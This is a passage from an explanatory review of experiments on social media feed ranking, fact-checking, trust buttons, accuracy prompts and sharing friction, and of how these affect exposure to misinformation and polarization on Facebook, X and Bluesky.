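Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts people follow. Among participants who started on the chronological feed, 11.7 percent of those switched to the ranked feed followed a conservative account at the end, compared with 8.0 percent of those who stayed on the chronological one. Posts from newly followed accounts keep appearing after the ranking is turned off. The chronological feeds of people who had switched contained about 60 percent more posts from conservative accounts than the chronological feeds of people who had not.

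The same mechanism could explain the null result at Meta. The 2020 experiment turned ranking off for people who had used it for years, and had no group seeing it for the first time. Wojcieszak's conclusion that algorithms don't influence opinions therefore goes beyond what the experiment tested. The experiment shows that removing a ranked feed for three months doesn't undo any effect the feed has already had.

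The evidence for an effect on X is limited too, since it comes from about 1,200 people on one platform in one summer. The asymmetry remained after the researchers reweighted the groups to match in age, education and other measured traits. But people who had chosen the chronological feed may still differ from the rest in ways the survey missed, such as a wish for control, and so may react differently to the same posts. The outcomes are also opinions, and a person can decide that immigration matters more than health care without believing anything false, so the experiment doesn't show whether ranking made anyone less accurately informed. The ranked feed lost more than half the news posts, which is more relevant to accuracy, but the researchers did not test how this affected what people knew.

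### Removing untrustworthy sources

The trial that removed untrustworthy sources addressed accuracy directly. It ran from September 24 to December 23, 2020, and removed most posts by these sources from the feeds of half of its nearly 16,000 volunteers. The researchers counted a source as untrustworthy if Meta's fact-checking partners had faulted it at least twice. The results appeared in *Science Advances* in July 2026.

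Exposure to untrustworthy content in the targeted feeds fell by about 70 percent. According to AdNews' *STUDY* (2026), Facebook users' average daily views of this content fell from 5.6 to 2.6, and Instagram users' fell from 22.9 to 10.6. Both drops were smaller, at 54 percent, presumably because people also saw these sources elsewhere in the apps. None of ten outcomes changed significantly, including belief in false claims, the ability to tell true from false, trust in the media and polarization. People who had seen the most untrustworthy content before the trial didn't change significantly either, though the estimates for them are less precise.

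The study also measured exposure across all 231 million adult US accounts on Facebook. Untrustworthy sources supplied 1.1 percent of what the median user saw, and 23 percent of users received nearly 80 percent of all exposure to those sources. Most of this exposure came from sources that users followed, and less came from recommendations or reshares. This supports the defence that users see what they choose to see, at least on Facebook in 2020. But Gauthier and colleagues' results show that ranking can affect whom people follow, so following a source doesn't prove that the user chose it independently.

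In *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (UTS, 2026), Marian-Andrei Rizoiu, a misinformation researcher at the University of Technology Sydney, calls the trial good science but warns against reading too much into it. The trial's definition of untrustworthy sources covered only those that fact-checkers had identified, and Meta's partners published only about 300 fact-checks in the United States in January 2020. For COVID-19 vaccines, one estimate put the total impact of unflagged misleading posts at 46 times that of flagged ones.

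Rizoiu also points out that the comparison feeds had unusually little untrustworthy content. From early November 2020, Meta ran 63 emergency measures to slow the spread of false claims for all users, which by one estimate cut the share of such content in ordinary feeds by about 24 percent. The treatment was also small, removing about three of the 250 posts that a Facebook user saw each day, or some 270 over three months. Twelve of the study's 30 authors are current or former Meta employees, although the lead academics took no money from the company and had the final say over the text.

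These objections narrow the result but don't overturn it. Someone who believes that sources known for spreading falsehoods are misleading many ordinary Facebook users would have expected at least one of the ten outcomes to change.

### Time on social media and false beliefs

Experiments test one change to a feed. Li and colleagues instead followed people over time to see whether they become worse at recognising false claims in periods when they use social media more. They surveyed one group of Americans five times around the 2020 election and another monthly for seven months during the COVID-19 pandemic. Software on the devices of 624 people in the first group and 1,010 in the second recorded their use of Facebook, Twitter, YouTube and Instagram.

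Before each survey, the researchers picked stories that had just drawn heavy engagement and established whether a central claim in each was true. Participants rated these claims from "definitely true" to "definitely false". Their average score was about 0.75, where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means telling true from false perfectly. The models compared each person with themselves over time, so lasting differences between people, such as education, could not distort the result.

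Recorded use was not significantly related to the score for any of the four platforms, even among people who named a platform as their most important news source. Self-reported use of YouTube, and of Twitter during the pandemic, was associated with very slightly better scores, but the researchers suspect this comes from errors in people's memory of their use.

One of them, R. Kelly Garrett, had run similar surveys in earlier elections. *Social media's contribution to political misperceptions in U.S. Presidential elections* (Garrett, 2019) reports that using social media for politics in 2012 was associated with slightly more false beliefs about Barack Obama, mainly among strong partisans. In 2016, there was no overall relationship between such use and false beliefs about campaign issues.

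The newer panels measured time spent on platforms, and an hour on YouTube can mean cooking lessons or conspiracy theories. The device records also came only from people who volunteered to be tracked. The panels rule out a large general effect of social media use on people's ability to recognise widely shared falsehoods. They provide much less evidence about the small group of people who see an extreme amount of them.

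### What short trials cannot detect

In these studies, ranking had its largest effects on what appears in a feed, smaller effects on how people feel as they read it, and the smallest on what they believe. On X, it changed views on current issues slightly but did not change party loyalty. Clementson takes the difference between the Meta and X experiments as a sign that persuasion varies with the platform, the population and the time. Ranking could also do harm that these study designs would not detect.

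An average across all users can hide harm concentrated in a few of them. Suppose untrustworthy sources mislead only the heaviest 2.5 percent of users, and removing those sources would cut belief in a false claim among them by 10 percentage points. Across all users, belief would fall by 0.25 points. In a trial with 8,000 people in each group, half of whom believe the claim, chance commonly produces differences of about 0.8 points, so the trial would probably miss the effect. Testing the heaviest users separately would leave about 200 people in each group, where chance differences of 5 points are common, and the trial would detect the effect only about half the time. On a platform with 231 million adult accounts, the same effect would mean nearly 580,000 fewer people believing the claim.

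Trials on individuals also miss effects that reach both groups. If a rumour takes off in ranked feeds and television then repeats it, people with altered feeds hear it too, and the comparison shows no difference. These trials also miss the changes in what authors write that Clementson describes. Milli and colleagues point out that such changes affect their own baseline. If authors have become angrier because ranking rewards anger, the chronological feed is angrier too, and the audit understates the effect of ranking.

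The trials, which lasted seven weeks or three months, were also too short to show whether a shift of 0.12 standard deviations would grow over several years, level off or fade once the issue left the news. People form political attitudes over decades, and most participants had used these platforms for years before the trials began.

Some short trials do change beliefs, which suggests that the choice of what to remove matters. In *The Elite Effect*, Jaidka, Lelkes and colleagues (2026) used a custom app to hide politicians' posts from people's X timelines, and they report that participants became less susceptible to misinformation and shared less low-credibility content. Many more people see and trust politicians than the fringe sources targeted in the Meta trial.

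Researchers can't repeat the Meta trial in the United States because Meta ended its American fact-checking programme in April 2025, along with the strikes that had identified untrustworthy sources. The academics who ran the trial say that exposure to content from such sources could now increase considerably, and that their results are little help in predicting the effects.

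## Which changes to feed ranking have been tested?

Meta's trial removed posts by faulted sources from people's feeds. Other researchers have kept the posts but changed their order, mostly without a platform's help. They simulated a feed, built their own on Bluesky, or used a browser extension that rearranges posts before the reader sees them. Most of these tests measured hostility between political camps, for which standard survey questions exist, and few measured accuracy.

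| Change to the ranking | Test | Main outcome | Did it measure accuracy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes count fully only if replies are also likely | Simulation built from X data | Exposure of low-credibility sources | By source, with a small check of claims |
| Heavy posters and toxic posts move down | 2,000 Bluesky users, 8 weeks | Outrage in the feed, impressions of other users, enjoyment | Only the accuracy of those impressions |
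| Hostile political posts move down | 1,256 X users, 10 days | Feelings towards the other party | No |
| Five different rankers | 9,386 users of Facebook, Reddit and X, 6 months | Polarization, time spent, user experience | Only knowledge of the news |
| Credible posts move up | Calculation on past X posts | Expected credibility of the feed | Yes, post by post |

### Requiring replies before likes count

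X adds up predicted reactions, so a post that few people will answer can still rank high if enough people will like or repost it. Li and Gao argue that this helps low-credibility sources. They divide reactions into instant ones (likes and reposts), which take a tap or two, and considered ones (replies and quotes), which require writing. With the 2023 weights of 0.5 for a like and 13.5 for a reply, a 27-point rise in the chance of a like makes up for a one-point fall in the chance of a reply, however likely the post is to get replies.

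A scoring rule has what Li and Gao call engagement fungibility if instant reactions can replace considered ones at a constant rate. They prove that any such rule puts posts in the same order as some weighted sum, so a researcher who tests enough different weights has in effect tested every such rule.

The study used 40.3 million posts about the 2024 US election, made between May and November 2024. The researchers could label the credibility of only 2.2 percent of the posts, based on the websites those posts linked to. Among labeled posts with the same total engagement, replies made up 33.0 percent of the replies, reposts and quotes on a low-credibility post and 46.4 percent on a mainstream post. On average, low-credibility posts got 1.6 replies and 3.7 reposts, and mainstream posts got 2.1 replies and 3.2 reposts.

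Li and Gao built a simulation to test different scoring rules. They trained a neural network to predict four reactions from 18 features of a post, its author and the time of day. A scoring rule combined the predictions, posts with higher scores got more simulated views, and simulated users then reacted. Li and Gao ran each rule on 2,500 low-credibility and 2,500 mainstream posts, changing only the rule.

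Changing the weights did little good. Of 2,083 sets of weights, 74.3 percent ranked low-credibility posts higher relative to mainstream ones than the 2023 weights did. Ignoring likes and reposts achieved only 6.9 percent of the improvement from Li and Gao's preferred remedy. The best set achieved 74.6 percent, but it ranked posts on quotes alone, which no platform is likely to do. The weights X published in August 2026 made no significant difference.

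### How the gate works

The remedy is to lower a post's score when the platform predicts few considered reactions. For example, a hypothetical post showing Spencer Pratt's unchanged vote total with the words "Share this before they delete it" would score lower if the platform predicted many reposts but few replies.

| Reaction | Type | Weight | Prediction | Adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | Instant | 0.5 | 60% | 0.300 |
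| Repost | Instant | 1 | 40% | 0.400 |
| Reply | Considered | 13.5 | 3% | 0.405 |
| Quote | Considered | 2 | 2% | 0.040 |
| **Sum** | | | | **1.145** |

The considered reactions add up to 0.445. The gate multiplies the whole sum by

gate = 1 ÷ (1 + e^((1 − considered part) ÷ 0.5))

The 1 inside the exponent is the threshold, and 0.5 sets how abruptly the gate opens. For this post the gate is 0.248, so the score falls from 1.145 to 0.284. A second post with the same sum, but with 1.045 of it from considered reactions, would keep 52 percent of its score, or 0.60. The gate therefore scores the second post about twice as high as the first, although X's formula scores them equally.

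In the simulation, the gate cut low-credibility posts' share of all views by 5 percent at this threshold and by 8 percent at a threshold of 2. Mainstream posts gained that share. Engagement per view rose by 17 percent, because the views went to posts that the ranker predicted would draw more reactions. Li and Gao tested 46 variations of the set-up, and the effect went in the same direction in all of them.

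These gains are small, and the comparison with the 2,083 sets of weights may overstate the gate's advantage because it lets the total number of views change with the rule. Li and Gao point out that strict gates distort this measure. They use shares of a fixed total to judge the gate's benefit, but not to compare the gate with other weights.

Li and Gao also describe the result as narrowing a "credibility gap", which could mislead a reader. Low-credibility posts in the simulation got fewer views than mainstream posts even under the ordinary formula, and the gate put them further behind. The advantage Li and Gao identify is over what these posts would get if the formula required replies. The study doesn't show that X's formula gives false posts more reach than true ones.

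The gate might also change feeds less on a real platform than in the simulation, where it left the top tenth of posts unchanged. X fills about 50 places from a few thousand candidates, or roughly the top 2 percent, so most of the reordering could happen among posts that nobody would have seen. The simulation ranks one pool of posts for everybody, while X ranks a separate pool for each viewer, so only a live test could show how much the gate would change.

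The threshold of 1 would also need to be reset. Li and Gao's network gives a typical labeled post a 24 to 28 percent chance of a reply, but X predicts what a single viewer will do. Posts in Li and Gao's data averaged 3.8 replies per 2,108 views, or about one reply per 550 views. With chances that low, almost every post would fall far short of the threshold.

### Are replies a sign of thought?

Li and Gao support their division of reactions by comparing posts that drew mostly replies with posts that drew mostly reposts. Long posts and posts by authors who appear on many users' lists drew relatively more replies. Posts in capital letters and posts with low-credibility links drew relatively more reposts. Three other ways of dividing the four reactions gave the same result, though the size of the effect varied.

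But people also reply because they are angry. Epstein and colleagues found that X users often replied to posts that went against their values. If the invented post said "Explain that" instead of "Share this", the predicted chance of a reply might rise from 3 to 20 percent. The gate's value would then be 0.97 and the post would score 3.34, almost twelve times its earlier score. A writer who understood the gate could get past it by provoking people. Li and Gao expect the gate to be harder to manipulate than the present formula because replies take effort. That is true of fake replies by bots, but less so of real replies from annoyed readers.

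The gate also failed a test on individual claims. Li and Gao had an AI model rate 400 posts as misleading, unclear or not misleading, without telling it how credible the linked sources were. The gate demoted the misleading posts slightly less than the others. They got the same result with 851 posts that had Community Notes, nearly all of which called the post misleading. They conclude that predicted reactions carry little information about whether a claim is true, and they don't present the gate as a detector of misinformation.

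They then trained a simple text classifier on the 400 rated posts and used it to lower the scores of posts it classified as misleading. At full strength, the classifier undid the gate's effect on posts that depend on instant reactions. At a low setting, the gate and classifier together demoted misleading posts more than others and kept 97 percent of the original effect. The classifier is a proof of concept, trained on only 400 posts about one election, and a platform would still have to decide what counts as misleading.

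### Demoting the heaviest posters on Bluesky

Bluesky lets outsiders write their own feeds, so researchers can test ranking formulas on real users. William Brady, who led the 2021 study of outrage on Twitter, did this with ten colleagues in *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* (2026). They recruited 2,000 American Bluesky users who identified as Democrats or Republicans and randomly assigned each to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 election. One feed was chronological, and another ranked posts by predicted engagement. The third, which they called "diversified extremity", also started from predicted engagement but made three changes.

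- It lowered posts by anyone who had posted more than five times in the past 24 hours, which is about the most active 1 percent of users. The count started again each day.
- It lowered political and social posts that a classifier considered toxic.
- It raised political and social posts that a classifier considered constructive.

The researchers piloted a small adjustment in which a fully constructive post with about 690 likes ranked equally with a fully toxic one with 1,000. This cut the toxic share of the 250 highest-ranked posts from 4.3 to 2.8 percent, close to the 2.9 percent among all Bluesky posts, and raised the constructive share from 0.9 to 2.0 percent.

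In the main experiment, the engagement-based feed showed about 37 percent more moral outrage and political content than the chronological feed before the election and nearly 80 percent more after it, according to Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment*. Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026) reports a 57.3 percent increase in political posts after the election, so the 80 percent figure may apply only to outrage. The diversified feed contained less outrage and toxicity than the engagement-based feed both before and after the election.

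Part of that result follows from the design, since a feed that demotes toxic posts will contain fewer of them. One of the journal's referees raised this objection before the experiment began, and Brady replied that moral or emotional posts need not be toxic, so it was worth testing whether they would decline too. The design also doesn't show which of the three changes caused the result. Kellogg Insight describes the feed as only turning down the loudest accounts, without judging content, but the paper's supplement shows that the formula scored toxicity and constructiveness directly. Nobody has yet tested a limit on heavy posters by itself.

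### What Bluesky users believed about one another

Each week, participants estimated how much of Bluesky's content was political, emotional or toxic, and how acceptable other users found toxic political posts. The researchers compared these estimates with a daily sample of about 100,000 posts and with what participants said about their own standards. These comparisons measured the accuracy of people's impressions of the platform, not of the posts' claims, and none of the three feeds would detect a false post that was written politely.

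People with the engagement-based feed thought that the users around them were more hostile to the other party than people with the chronological feed did. They were also worse at judging what others considered acceptable, though the researchers had expected the opposite error. According to Kellogg Insight, they thought other users were less tolerant of toxic posts than those users really were. Brady suggests that toxic posts often come with a crowd of people objecting to them, which makes disapproval look more common. (Northwestern's release quotes him as describing the reverse, but that would have been the expected result.)

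After the election, people with the diversified feed reported enjoying Bluesky more than people with the engagement-based feed did. Participants rated how much they agreed with statements such as "I look forward to engaging with content on BlueSky" and reported whether they meant to keep using it.

It is less clear whether the new feeds reduced engagement. The three groups didn't differ significantly in how often they liked, shared or posted moral, emotional or toxic content. But people rarely did these things, and for most types of content the data can rule out only very large changes, such as a fall of more than 50 to 70 percent. Participants had also agreed to log in twice a day and to interact at least three times a week, so someone who found the new feed dull and would normally have left had a reason to stay. Slightly more people dropped out of the chronological group than out of the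 other two, which fits what happened on Facebook and Instagram in 2020, though chance could explain a difference of this size.

Bluesky's users lean left, and many were new to the platform. The experiment was also too small to detect slight changes in participants' own feelings about the other party. A referee warned of this at the planning stage, and the researchers made perceptions their main outcome instead.

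### Moving hostile posts down on X

Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues did measure those feelings, in an experiment published in *Science* in 2025. They changed the feeds of 1,256 American X users without the company's cooperation, according to The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*. Participants installed a browser extension that sent each post to a large language model. The model looked for content including calls for political violence, attacks on democratic norms, and extreme hostility towards people from the other party, according to TechRepublic's *New Algorithmic Tool Shows Social Media Polarization Isn’t Inevitable*. The extension moved such posts further down the feed, where users could still see them if they kept scrolling.

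The effect on political hostility was 2.1 points on a "feeling thermometer", a scale from 0 to 100 on which people rate how warmly they feel about a party. Beckwith, who summarised the study for the journal's publisher, describes the evidence as causal, which is justified because the changes to people's feeds were randomised. The effect is small for a 100-point scale, but it was measured after only ten days, and the posts in question are a fraction of what anyone sees.

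The experiment concerned hostility, and some of the posts that moved down may have been true. The extension works only in a browser, but Makin reports in *Scientific American* that the researchers are exploring a version for apps, which is technically harder.

### Five rankers on three platforms

The largest test used the same method on more platforms and for longer. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) invited researchers to submit ideas for better ranking, and a panel of judges picked three. The team added two of its own, based on classifiers from Google's Jigsaw unit, which helped fund the study. From September 2024 to February 2025, a browser extension changed what 9,386 Americans saw on Facebook, Reddit and X. A control group kept the platforms' own ranking.

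| Ranker | What it changed | Change in polarization index |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Raised posts that showed compassion, curiosity or reasoning | Not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and lowered insults, outrage and attacks on groups | −0.042 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones in which the left or right departs from type | Not significant |
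| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones that an AI model expected both parties to find valuable | Not significant |
| Add News | Added news from 95 credible outlets of varied politics, up to 15 percent of the feed | −0.044 |

The index combines the feeling thermometer with questions about being friends with people from the other party, and is reported in standard deviations. Diverse Approval uses the bridging rule behind Community Notes, but with ratings predicted by an AI model instead of ratings from people.

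For all five rankers together, the index fell by 0.027 standard deviations. Participants felt warmer towards the other party and cooler towards their own, which narrowed the gap between the two ratings by 1.5 points. That gap has grown by about 0.6 points a year in the United States over the past four decades, so the change equals about two and a half years of growth.

The effect is tiny and barely meets the usual threshold for significance. Stray and colleagues named ten main outcomes in advance. If none of the rankers had any effect and the ten tests were independent, there would still be a 40 percent chance of at least one looking significant. In favour of the result, the estimates for all five rankers point in the same direction, and the effect is close to the 2.1 points from Piccardi's experiment. An earlier study, in which Facebook users subscribed to news outlets they disagreed with,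 found 0.96 points.

None of the rankers had a detectable effect on how much people knew about the news, the outcome closest to accuracy. This is surprising for Add News, which showed people reporting from credible outlets for months. When researchers removed reshared posts from people's Facebook feeds in 2020, those people knew less about the news, so removing news from a feed may reduce knowledge more than adding news increases it. People may also have scrolled past the extra news.

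### What the rankers cost in time and satisfaction

Time on the platforms changed very little. Compared with the control group, participants spent 22 fewer seconds a day on Facebook and 12 fewer on Reddit, but 19 more on X. The exception was Diverse Approval, which significantly reduced time on X. The overall rise on X suggests that its ranking formula wasn't holding people's attention as well as it could, so a company might be able to reduce hostility and slightly increase time spent there.

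Participants were slightly less happy with the platforms. An index of four questions about recent experiences fell by 0.038 standard deviations, mostly because of Add News (−0.068) and Challenging Stereotypes (−0.064). Stray and colleagues don't know why, but they suggest that negative news upsets people, that posts which contradict a reader's expectations can be unpleasant, and that both rankers replaced posts that people valued with posts from strangers. The ranker that raised bridging posts and lowered toxic ones reduced polarization and had no significant effect on the index.

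A platform that adopted one of these rankers might see larger or smaller effects. The extension did not work on phones, where people do most of their scrolling. Participants' friends kept their ordinary feeds, and people writing posts had no reason to change what they wrote, which is the limitation Clementson describes. Stray and colleagues expect the effect to grow if a whole platform changes, because writers would adapt to the new formula. Writers could also learn to sound compassionate while saying the same things as before.

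Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension, only 9,386 kept it for a week and answered a survey, and the last survey received 3,739 responses. Those who left didn't differ measurably from those who stayed. Even so, the results come from people who were willing to let an extension rearrange their feeds for months.

### Ranking posts by credibility

A feed ranker can use accuracy directly if posts have accuracy scores. Bayiz, Amini and Topcu (2026) propose a way to do this for individual posts on X in *Pareto Optimal Re-ranking with Semi-Automated Content Credibility Detection*. They define a post's credibility as the chance that a random human rater would not call it misinformation, and estimate it from Community Notes. Each "helpful" rating of a note counts as a vote for the note's verdict, and each "not helpful" rating counts as a vote against it. An AI model that has searched news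 articles adds a fixed number of votes.

Suppose a note calls a post misleading, and 30 raters find the note helpful while 10 don't. The post's credibility is 10 ÷ 40 = 0.25. If the AI model rates the post accurate and its rating counts as 10 votes, the credibility rises to 20 ÷ 50 = 0.40.

The method then reorders the platform's list to put credible posts near the top, where people are more likely to see them, and subtracts a penalty for each place a post moves from its original position. For example, a feed shows a rumour (credibility 0.2), then a local news report (0.7), then a careful explanation (0.9), and the chances that a reader sees them are 80, 64 and 51 percent respectively. Multiplying each post's credibility by its chance of being seen and adding the results gives 1.07. Swapping the rumour and the explanation raises the total to 1.27. Each of them moves two places, so the swap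 raises the total after the penalty only if the penalty is below about 0.05 per place.

Bayiz and colleagues penalize changes to the platform's original order as a stand-in for lost engagement. They assume that this order reflects what keeps people reading, so a list that stays close to it should lose little engagement. The method needs only the finished list, not the platform's scores, so a browser extension could apply it. They tested it on past X posts, 2,400 from each year from 2021 to 2024, and found that it came within 7 percent of the best possible compromise between credibility and the platform's order. No live users saw the reordered feeds, so the test didn't measure whether people would read less or believe fewer false claims.

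The credibility score counts raters' votes without accounting for their politics, a problem X's bridging formula is meant to solve. In the earlier example with 900 raters in one camp and 100 in the other, 82 percent of raters approved of the first note, but X would have kept it hidden. If that note called a post misleading, Bayiz and colleagues' formula would give the post a credibility of 0.18. Notes also arrive late, so in a post's first hours the score would rest on the AI model alone. For breaking news, the model may find no article to check the post against.

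The closest live test, the Meta trial, changed no measured belief. An experiment by Jason Burton and colleagues was more encouraging. The University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized beliefs* ("SoMe" means social media) reports that simple changes to how an algorithm selects content affected the accuracy of the beliefs people formed. Burton concludes that ranking by engagement isn't the only workable model, but he doubts that companies will adopt alternatives that threaten profits.

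### Letting users choose their feeds

All of these experiments put people in a feed that someone else had designed, whereas Bluesky lets users choose. Its default feed is chronological, and users can add any of thousands of feeds built by other people, such as one for political science or one for the day's most popular posts. Extensions like the one Bayiz and colleagues describe could go further by letting each reader decide whose judgments of credibility to trust, with the data stored on the reader's own device.

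Letting people choose their feed keeps one company from deciding what counts as toxic or credible. It also lets people act on their stated preferences, which Milli and colleagues could test only with a hypothetical feed. But the choice helps only people who use it, and most participants in Gauthier and colleagues' experiment were using X's default feed when they joined the study.

Letting users choose their own filters and feeds may also help least the people who see the most false material. In Meta's 2020 data, most exposure to untrustworthy sources came from accounts that users followed. People who follow such accounts on purpose have little reason to filter them out, and could just as easily pick a feed that shows more of them.

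When the Bluesky experiment ended, participants could keep their assigned feed. The number of people who accept such an offer and still use the feed months after the payments stop would be better evidence of demand than a survey.

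## Can different buttons, delays and writing tools make posts more accurate?

Without changing how it ranks posts, a platform can add a button, interrupt someone who is about to share, hide the like count, allow more characters or check a draft for errors. Researchers have tested some of these changes on millions of real users and others only in surveys or computer simulations, and a few are still proposals.

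### Trust and distrust buttons

In *Changing the incentive structure of social media platforms*, Globig, Holtz and Sharot tested "trust" and "distrust" buttons, which, unlike a "like" button, record whether readers believe a post. In their first experiment, 106 American Democrats and Republicans saw 100 news posts from PolitiFact, half of them true. They could press any combination of "like", "dislike", "trust" and "distrust", or skip the post. The table shows how often they pressed each button, calculated from the reported averages.

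| Button | True posts | False posts |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 22% | 16% |
| Trust | 33% | 23% |
| Dislike | 22% | 25% |
| Distrust | 26% | 42% |

People were better at telling true posts from false ones with the new trust and distrust buttons, and they used them more often than the old buttons. A single press is still weak evidence of whether a post is true, since participants trusted almost a quarter of the false posts and distrusted about a quarter of the true ones.

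The researchers then tested whether people share more carefully when they expect this kind of feedback. New participants decided which posts to share and, after each one, saw how many others had reacted. They believed the reactions were live, but the numbers came from the first experiment. In the second experiment, each of 288 people saw either one kind of count or none. In the third, each of 391 people saw either both a positive and a negative count or none.

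| Experiment | Feedback on shared posts | True posts shared | False posts shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second | None | 32% | 24% |
| Second | Likes | 37% | 29% |
| Second | Trusts | 39% | 22% |
| Second | Distrusts | 41% | 24% |
| Third | None | 26% | 25% |
| Third | Likes and dislikes | 33% | 28% |
| Third | Trusts and distrusts | 41% | 31% |

Globig and colleagues measured the gap between how many true and false posts people shared. It was widest with trust or distrust feedback in both the second and third experiments. In the second, people who saw trusts also shared fewer false posts than people who saw likes. In the third, people who saw trusts and distrusts shared the most posts of both kinds. A reader's feed would have had a better mix of posts, but also a few more false ones than with no feedback.

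The researchers also fitted a model of decision-making to participants' choices and response times. The results suggest that people with trust feedback gave more weight to signs that a post was true or false, rather than demanding more evidence before deciding. In three of four experiments, these people were also slightly better at judging the posts' accuracy afterwards.

In the second experiment, Democrats shared true posts about 21 percentage points more often than false ones, and Republicans only 2 points more often. Trust feedback narrowed the difference between the parties. For the third experiment, the researchers kept only posts that both parties had trusted at similar rates, which left out the posts where people were most likely to use a trust button to show party loyalty.

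The team that ran the habit experiments has since tested a Trust button in its own simulations of Facebook. Participants gave more trusts to accurate posts, even when these went against their politics. They shared more accurately after receiving trusts on 80 posts than on 16. The team cites Reddit, where votes are supposed to reward useful posts, as a sign that such a system can attract users. But Reddit also has volunteer moderators and communities organised by topic, so its growth is poor evidence that any one button attracts users.

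A live platform would raise problems that these simulations avoid. Suppose a false post reaches 2,000 people and a true one reaches 1,000. At the rates in the first table, the false post collects about 460 trusts and the true one about 330, so a platform that displayed raw totals would make the false post look more trustworthy. Showing trusts per view would fix that, but it wouldn't stop a campaign in which supporters agree to press "trust" on everything their side posts. The bridging method from Community Notes could help, but it would have to wait for raters from both sides. People on a real platform also want to please their friends and sometimes to earn payouts. No major platform has adopted the button.

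### Reminding people about accuracy

An accuracy prompt reminds people to think about whether news is true before they share it, without telling them which news is false. The best-known version asks them to rate one unrelated headline. In a field test published in 2021, Gordon Pennycook and colleagues sent this request by private message to 5,379 Twitter users who had shared links to Breitbart or Infowars. Over the next day, these users linked to slightly higher-quality news sites on average.

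Most of the evidence comes from surveys in which people report what they would share. Pennycook and David Rand pooled 20 of their group's experiments, with 26,863 Americans, in *Accuracy prompts are a replicable and generalizable approach*. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average intention to share was 0.341 for false headlines and 0.396 for true ones. After an accuracy prompt, it was 0.309 for false headlines and 0.404 for true ones. The gap between true and false grew by 72 percent, while the intention to share false headlines fell by 10 percent. The 72 percent figure sounds more impressive because the original gap was so small.

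Other studies have found smaller effects. The original experiment nearly tripled the gap between people's willingness to share true and false content, but a replication with 1,583 people, led by Roozenbeek (2021), found no significant effect in its first round and only a small one when the data from both rounds were combined. Offer-Westort, Rosenzweig and Athey (2022), in *Battling the Coronavirus 'Infodemic' Among Social Media Users in Kenya and Nigeria*, tested several interventions on about 15,000 people through Facebook Messenger. Accuracy nudges cut the intention to share misinformation by 4.9 percent, while warning flags and suggested related articles had no detectable effect.

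*Reducing misinformation sharing at scale using digital accuracy prompt ads* (Lin and Pennycook, 2024) reports the strongest test of real behaviour. For 33 million Facebook users, researchers at Meta either replaced some ads with accuracy prompts or left the ordinary ads in place. Users in the treatment group got an average of 3.2 prompts over three weeks. Among people who had shared misinformation the week before, the first prompt reduced the number who shared any in the next hour by 2.6 percent, from about 219 to about 213 in every 10,000. Over the full three weeks, Lin and Pennycook found no significant effect.

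A separate academic team used Twitter ads to show users about three prompts a day for at least eight days, rotating 50 videos so that people wouldn't ignore them. This made active users who had previously shared low-quality links 3.7 to 6.3 percent less likely to do so again.

| Test | What changed | Effect on false or low-quality posts |
|---|---|---|
| Pennycook and Rand's 20 survey experiments | One prompt or several | 10% lower intention to share |
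| Offer-Westort and colleagues | One nudge on Messenger | 4.9% lower intention to share |
| Lin and Pennycook, Facebook | One ad, effect in the next hour | 2.6% fewer sharers among recent sharers |
| Lin and Pennycook, Facebook | About three ads in three weeks | None detected |
| Lin and Pennycook, Twitter | About three ads a day | 3.7–6.3% lower chance of sharing among recent sharers |

The results on fading are more consistent than they first seem. In the pooled surveys, the effect lasted through a session of 20 to 30 headlines, but a session takes only minutes. The Facebook trial suggests that the effect of an occasional reminder wears off before the next one arrives, while the Twitter trial suggests that frequent reminders can sustain an effect for a week or so. It is unknown whether people would start to ignore three prompts a day after several months.

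A prompt also works only on claims that people already doubt. Across 15 of the survey experiments, the less accurate a headline seemed, the more a prompt reduced sharing of it, with a correlation of 0.77. After a prompt, people would probably still share a screenshot from a reputable news site showing a candidate with no new votes. In the eight surveys that checked whether people were paying attention, the third of participants who failed most of the checks showed no significant improvement, and many people scrolling through a feed are surely no more attentive.

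Researchers disagreed for years about whether accuracy prompts work on American conservatives. Martel, Rathje and colleagues, a team drawn from both sides, settled part of the dispute by analysing 21 studies with 27,828 participants. Prompts improved what Republicans and conservatives shared in all 70 versions of the analysis. Prompts that ask people to judge a single headline worked better for Democrats than for Republicans in some versions.

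A related approach is to show people short videos that warn about manipulation techniques, such as emotional language. A field experiment on YouTube found that these videos helped viewers recognise the techniques. The largest average effect was a Cohen's h of 0.13, which is about the difference between 50 and 56.5 percent of viewers answering correctly. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) used this effect in a model of Twitter and found small reductions in the spread of posts from untrustworthy sources. The model assumes that the lesson lasts a month and that people who recognise manipulation also share less of it, so the real reductions may be even smaller.

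### Pauses before sharing

Friction is a small effort or delay added before an action such as sharing. Platforms usually try to remove it. In *The case against efficiency*, Garland, Bak-Coleman and colleagues (2026) argue that platforms sacrifice deliberation and trust when they make everything quick in order to raise engagement and advertising revenue.

In 2020, Twitter began asking people who were about to retweet an article they hadn't opened whether they wanted to read it first. The company reported that people opened articles 40 percent more often after seeing the prompt, and that some then decided not to retweet. Twitter didn't report whether the articles people went on to share were more accurate.

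Before the US election that autumn, Twitter also changed the retweet button so that pressing it opened a comment box, which people could leave empty. Retweets and quote tweets together fell by about 20 percent. People wrote more quotes, but 45 percent of the additional ones consisted of a single word of agreement and 70 percent had fewer than 25 characters. Twitter restored the old button in December. The trial gives reason to doubt Li and Gao's proposed gate, which treats quotes as a sign of thought, because people wrote quotes with hardly any thought once the platform steered them towards quoting.

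In *Friction Interventions to Curb the Spread of Misinformation on Social Media*, Jahn, Rendsvig and colleagues (2023) used a simulation to examine why slowing people down might not be enough. Each simulated user has a feed that holds a limited number of posts. At each step, an active user is equally likely to write a new post or share one from the feed. Every post has unrelated scores for quality and for how engaging it is. Users normally choose what to share in proportion to engagement. Friction stops some attempts to share, and users who encounter it may learn to choose in proportion to quality instead.

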